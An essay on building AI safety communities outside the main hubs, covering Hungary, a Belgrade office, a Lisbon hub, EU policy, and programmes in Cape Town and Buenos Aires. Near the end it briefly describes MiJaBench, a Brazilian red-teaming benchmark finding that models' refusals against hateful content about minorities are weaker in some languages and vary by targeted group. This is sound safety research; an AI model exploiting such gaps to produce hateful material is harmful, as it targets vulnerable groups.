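A safety researcher objected that AI safety, apart from governance, is not a local problem. A neural network behaves the same way in Budapest as in Berkeley, so the researcher thought people would do better to fill gaps in the field than to copy an existing organisation in a new place. Gáspár agreed that the problem is not local but thought the benefits of local groups justified them anyway. His reply is convincing for career advice, friendships and payroll, where being nearby helps. It is weaker for teaching material, which the researcher already recommended to newcomers far more often than the BlueDot course itself.

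Neither side had figures on cost. When another reader asked whether a donation to local groups produced more research than a donation to BlueDot, Gáspár guessed that the best groups might do better but doubted that anyone had checked rigorously. Volunteers keep some courses very cheap. One network, AIS Collab, had taught about 400 people for the price of a Zoom subscription. A former organiser of AIS ANZ, who had also taught for BlueDot, expected local groups to compete best at top universities and in cities such as San Francisco, London, Washington and Brussels. Gáspár still advised most people to recommend BlueDot unless there was a good group nearby. For experienced professionals, he also preferred BlueDot to a local course run by students or recent graduates, which might put them off.

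The Hungarian organiser who replied to the Edinburgh essay was less worried about brain drain than most organisers outside the hubs. The organiser saw moving as a personal choice and did not want to push anyone either way beyond giving honest advice about impact. Many people will stay for personal reasons. The organiser thought local organisations would work better as cheap stepping stones to international ones in animal welfare than in AI safety. A new animal charity can find useful work in almost any country, whereas a junior safety researcher needs a supervisor, and few supervisors live in Budapest.

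Gáspár has since left Hungary too. EA UK appointed him as its director in 2026, and he moved to London. His profile still lists him as leading AI Safety Hungary, but it may be out of date. He has seven years' experience of building groups, including two as a part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which supports groups across the continent. Britain benefits from that experience, and organisers elsewhere who read his guides might too. Whether his move hurts Hungary depends on the staff he left behind.

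### A cheap office in Belgrade

Serbia's organisers tried to attract people that other countries keep out. Citizens of most Western countries can spend three months in every six in Serbia without a visa. Russians and Chinese can stay indefinitely if they cross the border once a month, which takes about three hours and costs about €25. In *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening*, Dušan Nešić (2023) invited researchers to rent a place in a Belgrade office for €150 a month, with subsidies for those who needed them.

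The office cost about €550 a month, including electricity and internet, and had room for 10 to 15 people. The Swiss grant for Zurich's co-working space would have covered the Belgrade office's costs for about 14 years. The landlords charged a low rent because they liked the project. Nešić, who had founded EA Serbia and ENAIS, ran the office as a volunteer alongside a full-time job.

He hoped to have about five people there at any time. Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, an appeal for funds on Manifund, reports that after ten months only one researcher worked in the hub's office most days. A handful of others had visited, including people from Timaeus and from PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship. Some early visitors were British and Russian citizens who needed to spend time outside the EU because of visa limits. One regular user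 went on to the PIBBSS fellowship, and another was being considered for a job at Timaeus.

The office also helped Nešić at home, which he had not expected. Academics took him more seriously once he could offer researchers a room, and he found he had more influence with politicians. A team drafting a Serbian law on AI safety met at the office about once a month.

The rent money ran out in mid-2024, and for a while Nešić paid the difference himself. The EA Infrastructure Fund had supported EA Serbia but declined to pay for the office. Austin Chen of Manifund gave several small sums, but worried that they might keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable. Belgrade AI Safety shared this worry and asked for the salary of a project manager, who could advertise the office and run courses. Nešić's Manifund account shows one later donation of $5,000, roughly eight months' rent,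 and then a withdrawal of $7,173. He has not updated the appeal since 2024 or announced that the office has closed, so it is unclear whether it still exists.

Nešić also defended the office as insurance. If it had existed in early 2022, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gathered there while they looked for something permanent. Spare desks are worth having if another crisis comes, but it is hard to raise money every year for a crisis that has not happened. As it was, people came for a few weeks or months because they were allowed to enter Serbia. Few had a reason to stay, since there was almost no AI safety work in Belgrade apart from what they brought with them.

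### Lisbon and the plan to copy it

The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, who writes as CalEA, is not Portuguese. CalEA noticed that Portugal had no AI safety group, found local people to help start one, and reports that many others who "just needed somewhere to go" then got in touch. In August 2026 CalEA proposed doing the same elsewhere by sending experienced founders, or "free agents", to spend three to six months at a time in cities without a group.

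The visitor would bring money and a written playbook and do most of the setup. A local person, paid a competitive local salary, would own the project from the start, so it would not need a handover when the visitor left. The visitor would then check in from abroad every week or two. CalEA wants at least four new hubs in the first year. Each should run a fellowship with at least ten graduates and get at least five people into further fellowships or AI safety jobs.

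CalEA concedes that other organisations may hire the local leaders away, or that the leaders may want to move to London or San Francisco. It responds that hubs change constantly and that other groups have found successors. Some have, but CEA concluded from years of funding groups that a group's success depends heavily on its leader. The plan's target makes the problem worse, because a new group that gets its five best people into fellowships abroad has met its goal but may have lost everyone who could take over.

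One reader was "quite skeptical" because starting a group takes local knowledge and contacts, and preferred expanding the help that existing organisations give to new organisers. Giving ownership to a local person partly addresses this concern, but it does not explain why the visitor has to be there in person, when Gáspár and ENAIS already offered advice to new groups by video call. CalEA replied to similar doubts that general appeals rarely move people to act, while a person who turns up and gives them a task often does. Lisbon is weak evidence for that so far, because the hub was still preparing its first fellowship when CalEA published the plan, and nobody could yet say what its graduates would do.

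An organiser in Zurich has proposed that volunteers start a group in one city as a cheap test of demand and expand it to the whole country if it works. The strongest national groups would then found a European body that could pay for new groups where none exist. Volunteers at AI Safety Bulgaria instead began by teaching online courses to the whole country and only later started meeting in Sofia. ENAIS already connects groups across Europe, but the Zurich organiser thinks it has too little money to play the larger role. The Zurich proposal is slower than CalEA's approach but less likely to leave a country with an office for which there is no demand.

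### What a small country can do about AI policy

CalEA would give priority to the seven EU countries that appeared to have no AI safety community: Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta and Romania. Estonia and Romania look the most promising. The main reason to focus on EU countries is that every member state elects members of the European Parliament, so even a group in Malta has someone to talk to about EU law. The EU has passed the AI Act, and companies elsewhere often follow European rules to keep selling in Europe.

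Malta has 6 of the European Parliament's 720 members, and the Parliament amends and votes on laws that the European Commission drafts. A small country may have more influence through its government, which also votes on EU laws alongside the other 26. In either case, much of the work happens in Brussels, itself a policy hub, so a Maltese specialist who wants to shape the AI Act may have to move there. Gáspár noted in 2025 that nobody in Brussels had the job of helping experienced newcomers find their way into AI policy.

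Middle powers are countries with some international influence but no leading AI companies. In January 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that safety advocates in these countries were wrong to press their governments to support limits on AI development even when this goes against the country's own interests. He argued that politicians then stop trusting them on other questions. Leicht wants advocates to help their countries use AI well, protect themselves against its harms and avoid strategic blunders. A country that became stronger in this way might later have some influence over how others develop AI. A Canadian reader was relieved by this argument, having seen no way to contribute except by getting a job at an American organisation.

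Leicht's warning applies less inside the EU. Canada can do little on its own to an American AI company, whereas EU law binds any company that sells its models in Europe, and each member state helps to write that law. But a member state's politicians still answer to their own voters. If an Estonian group starts by asking for stricter rules that Estonian businesses oppose, officials may not meet with it again. By Leicht's reasoning, the group should start with something the government already wants, such as protecting public services from AI-assisted hacking, and raise the AI Act once officials have found the group useful. Leicht has asked the major funders to issue calls for proposals for this kind of work.

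## South Africa and Argentina: when moving is costly or barred

An Australian with a job offer in San Francisco can apply for a visa reserved for Australians. South Africans and Argentines have no such visa, so they usually need an employer to sponsor them. An employer may not sponsor a junior researcher if someone similar already lives nearby. Flights also cost more, and savings in rand or pesos run out quickly in Berkeley.

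Lack of money can push people out of the field before they apply for a job abroad. In 2023 a Brazilian organiser of Condor Camp, which introduced university students to AI safety, wrote that young people in poorer countries often help pay their families' bills and can't afford months of uncertain income. Many projects stalled after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded a lot of effective altruist work. When funding resumed months later, some of the people running them had already left.

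Creating a local AI safety job adds much more when the person hired would otherwise take an ordinary software job than when they have an offer from London. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's work is worth 2 units in a hub and 1 at home. A graduate who has a 10% chance of reaching a hub, and will otherwise leave the field, can expect to contribute 0.2 units a year. A local job raises that to 1. Waiting for a hub job is better only if the chance of getting one is above 50%. However, a local job without a supervisor might be worth only 0.2, in which case creating it gains nothing. The real odds are unknown, because organisers in both countries have mostly counted the people who won places and not those who gave up.

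### Global and narrow community building

Kaleem (2023), in *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, is among those who doubt that the movement should spend much on recruiting in such countries. Kaleem grew up in South Africa, moved to the United States for university in 2016 and then worked mainly with American student groups. Kaleem contrasts two approaches. "Global EA" means spreading the movement's ideas as widely as possible, since people anywhere might use them to do far more good. It includes funding groups outside the main centres of power and at universities outside the world's top 100 or 200. "Narrow EA" means trying to recruit the few people who are assumed to have most of the influence.

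Kaleem had believed strongly in the global approach but now leaned towards the narrow one. Flying someone to a British or American conference from South Africa or India often cost about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and visas added to the cost. The movement was also far from running out of potential recruits in Britain and the United States. Kaleem felt guilty about the money spent on moving to America to do work that Kaleem thought a local graduate could have done equally well.

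This is an argument against both talent export and local groups, since a recruit in Boston needs neither an office in Cape Town nor a visa. But the cost of travel matters much more for a weekend conference than for a long programme. A three-month fellowship in Cape Town in 2026 budgeted about $20,500 per person, of which roughly $1,000, or 5%, was for travel.

Several readers thought Kaleem undervalued people like Kaleem. One put the cost of a move at perhaps $5,000 to $100,000, which is small compared with a lifetime of useful work. Another pointed out that if someone from Boston had taken Kaleem's job, that person's previous work would have gone undone. The second reply depends on good organisers being scarce. Few potential recruits in Britain and America are ready to run a programme, even if Kaleem is right that there are plenty of them.

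Other replies supported spending the money abroad. One reader argued that it goes further in poorer countries and so should bring in more people, and that work on health, farm animals and biosecurity often needs people with local knowledge and influence. They would still give priority to Oxford and Harvard, but would put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of less influential British universities such as Durham. They also suggested helping people into government careers in a country with a very small population, because small countries have disproportionate influence in international bodies. Someone who firmly favoured the narrow approach called this a very good point that was new to them. The argument applies better to Malta than to South Africa or Argentina, which have much larger populations but the same single vote in the UN General Assembly.

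The choice also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Another commenter noted that if Nigeria is a global power in 50 years, building a community there now could be a good investment. This is a weak reason for someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within five years.

Kaleem knew of little empirical evidence for the narrow view and accepted that the choice between the two might be a false one. The replies also offered mostly reasoning rather than empirical evidence. Kaleem mainly asked funders to say openly which approach they follow, so that organisers in places like South Africa would not waste years guessing.

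### Starting where there is no field

The Condor Camp organiser wanted more people in poorer countries to work on AI safety but thought a careless start could do lasting damage. If the first safety advocates an official meets are amateurish, the official can easily turn to one of the many other groups with views on AI. New organisers should therefore begin by teaching a small group and getting early feedback from experienced people, and approach senior decision-makers only once they have a track record.

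The organiser also knew of people who had taken AI safety seriously, emigrated for fellowships and ended up at the leading companies, making AI systems more capable. If that is common, a group that sends people abroad could be supplying staff to the companies it worries about. These were anecdotes, though, and one reader replied that by 2023 there was less reason to worry about accidentally speeding up AI. The organiser accepted that too much caution might waste a period of unusual public interest.

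A country can lose someone's best work without that person leaving. Critics of charities in poorer countries call this brain misallocation. Foreign donors may pay well by local standards, so charities can attract capable people who would have done more good in a business, a ministry or a university. An AI safety group would make the same mistake if it persuaded a talented civil servant to resign and run introductory courses. The group would struggle to detect this from its own results, which would include the courses but not the work the civil servant gave up.

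Dependence on foreign money can also make local institutions suspicious. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, estimates that Open Philanthropy gave roughly $800,000 to build AI safety capacity there, and finds no funding specifically for safety at the national science councils. The author thinks universities are reasonably wary of appearing to serve an American agenda. These universities could provide the permanent jobs the field lacks.

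### From a small grant to a fellowship in Cape Town

In January 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $12,000 for AI safety research and organising in South Africa. The Transformative AI Fund has since replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

Also in 2023, the effective altruism group at the University of Cape Town organised *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*. One of the speakers was Benjamin Sturgeon, an independent researcher who later became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa (AISSA), the national group.

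Condor Camp taught 24 people for a week in South Africa in November 2024. It spent $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant. *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, its report on Manifund, says that participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Eight people applied for entry-level positions and all passed the first screening, but only two reached later stages.

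The camp also asked participants what stood in their way. The number worried about a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8 over the week, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. A week of teaching could address the lack of knowledge. It may also have shown participants how few paid positions there were, which would explain the increased worry about funding.

The South African group AISSA ran two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, it said it had helped at least ten people make major decisions to move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and a software engineer at BlueDot Impact. It had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from UK AISI, part of the British government, for research on how to test AI systems, which nobody needed a British visa to do.

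The appeal was for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. AISSA ran the programme with the University of Cape Town and two international partners, the Cooperative AI Foundation and PIBBSS, which had also sent visitors to the Belgrade office. One of the programme's stated purposes was to give researchers an alternative to countries with restrictive visa rules.

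More than 1,000 people applied. AISSA wanted 12 to 15 fellows but had money for only six when it made the appeal. It eventually took ten, which comes to about $205,000 at the budgeted cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund $30,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed.

The fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other leading institutions, and research managers helped with their projects and careers. Such mentoring is one way to address the shortage of senior researchers outside the hubs. Two fellows built a tool to explore whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate. Another designed a test of whether agents share private information only when appropriate. More than 80 people came to the closing presentations.

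The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. With eight countries represented, at most three fellows were from South Africa and at most four from Africa. The announcement doesn't report how many stayed in Cape Town or found work afterwards. AISSA's director, Leo Hyams, called the programme proof that the group could run world-class programmes from Cape Town, but it is much weaker evidence that South Africans can now build careers at home.

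Still, the Cape Town fellowship attracted far more interest than the cheap desks in Belgrade. It offered $3,000 a month, accommodation, flights and a mentor, so people had reasons to come besides being allowed into the country.

The fellowship has already led to a larger programme. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* invited about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, on the same stipend and with letters to support their visa applications. PIBBSS had held its previous fellowship in London. Visiting researchers will spend money and give talks, but most will presumably leave in February.

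The university may do more to keep people. It hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which is backed by the British and Canadian governments, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub's *About the Hub* page lists positions for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. These positions are mostly short, but they belong to a South African institution and do not depend on effective altruist funders.

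### Using the professors already in Buenos Aires

Argentina's organisers also worked through a university. Open Philanthropy gave $77,000 for AISAR, a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, according to the grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised the programme, which paired students with established researchers at the university's Institute of Computer Science. It aimed to train the students and encourage the university to do more AI safety research.

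The mentors already had jobs in Buenos Aires, so the programme did not have to hire senior people or persuade them to move there. A professor who becomes interested in AI safety while supervising one student may go on to supervise others. But a good computer scientist may know little about AI safety and might steer students towards familiar problems. Arcuschin at least had links to a hub, having earlier sought money for a month's research before starting at MATS.

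The first round had six scholars in the second half of 2025. If the whole grant was spent, the round cost about $12,800 per scholar. It lasted twice as long as the Cape Town fellowship and didn't involve flying in a cohort from around the world. AISAR then planned a second round for 15. One of the first scholars, Eitan Sprejer, went on to a fellowship at Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety research sprints, and co-wrote papers accepted at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. There seems to be no public account of what the other five did next.

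Sprejer and Luca De Leo lead the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), a community group founded in 2024. BAISH's *Our Team* notes that De Leo received an LTFF grant to learn safety research skills. De Leo has since worked mainly in operations and communication, and now helps run what is probably the largest AI safety group in Latin America. A funder that judged the grant only by research papers would have missed much of what followed.

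BAISH has more than 250 members in its online chat and attracts 50 to 80 people to its monthly events, about half of them newcomers. In its Manifund appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH says it was instrumental in placing at least five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety roles at organisations such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours. It also helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes. The programmes it lists add up to 25 places, so some people probably attended more than one. Eight of those places were on ML4Good's short courses, which are not comparable to a job.

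BAISH aims to prepare people for work "locally or abroad" and does not publish how many of the five still live in Argentina. Some may work remotely. Getting a job has not stopped people from supporting the group, which has 16 volunteers. Its directors donated the money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers, because the group's earlier grants could not cover salaries.

A full-time salary in Buenos Aires would cost $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. The roughly $96,000 that Kyriacos requested for a year's salary in Australia would cover that salary for more than two and a half years. BAISH has since received $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, the full amount it requested to employ one full-time and one half-time organiser for six months. These figures support the claim that money goes further in poorer countries, though six months is a short contract for someone supporting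 a family.

An organiser in Bogotá who wants to copy BAISH found that organisers' spare time limited the work more than talent or money did. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a research weekend there that attracted 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant. Paying one organiser in such a city might therefore achieve more than paying for another round of flights to London.

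With another $18,000, BAISH would hire someone to lead work on governance and start a think tank to advise Argentine politicians. The Condor Camp organiser advised newcomers to postpone this step. BAISH has a better case for trying than a new group, since it has two years' experience and has found advisers who know the subject, but its record so far is in training and technical research.

### Why the region still exports people

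The Brazilian survey concludes that the Buenos Aires group, though successful, still mostly sends people elsewhere. Its members publish research but do much of it in weekend sprints. The author found no university laboratory in Latin America with a permanent technical safety programme. BAISH lists a sister organisation, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research, at the University of Buenos Aires. This organisation could become such a laboratory if it had secure funding and permanent staff.

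Larger grants have not always produced a lasting institution. Open Philanthropy gave $390,155, about five times the Argentine grant, for a research programme on catastrophic AI risks at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The resulting fellowship has closed, as has Condor Camp. Their graduates may still be doing good work, so the closures don't mean the grants failed. But students in Mexico City who become interested in AI safety now can't apply to the fellowship.

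Latin Americans are also particularly well placed to do some safety work. Language models' safeguards are often weaker in languages with little training data, and fixes made in English frequently do not carry over. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese of whether models can be made to produce harmful material about different minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate could change sharply depending on which group the request targeted.

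People who know the local language and its insults are more likely to notice where a model's safeguards fail, which partly answers the safety researcher who saw no reason to do technical work in Budapest instead of Berkeley. A Brazilian in California has that knowledge too, but the university in Goiás can recruit many native speakers who would never get an American visa.

A commenter working on similar questions in Chile doubted that such opportunities are common. The commenter wrote that people there strongly preferred local projects but could seldom make a strong case for their impact, and that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. That may well be decisive for someone who can move to one of those places, but others have to compare the local project with whatever else they could do in Santiago.
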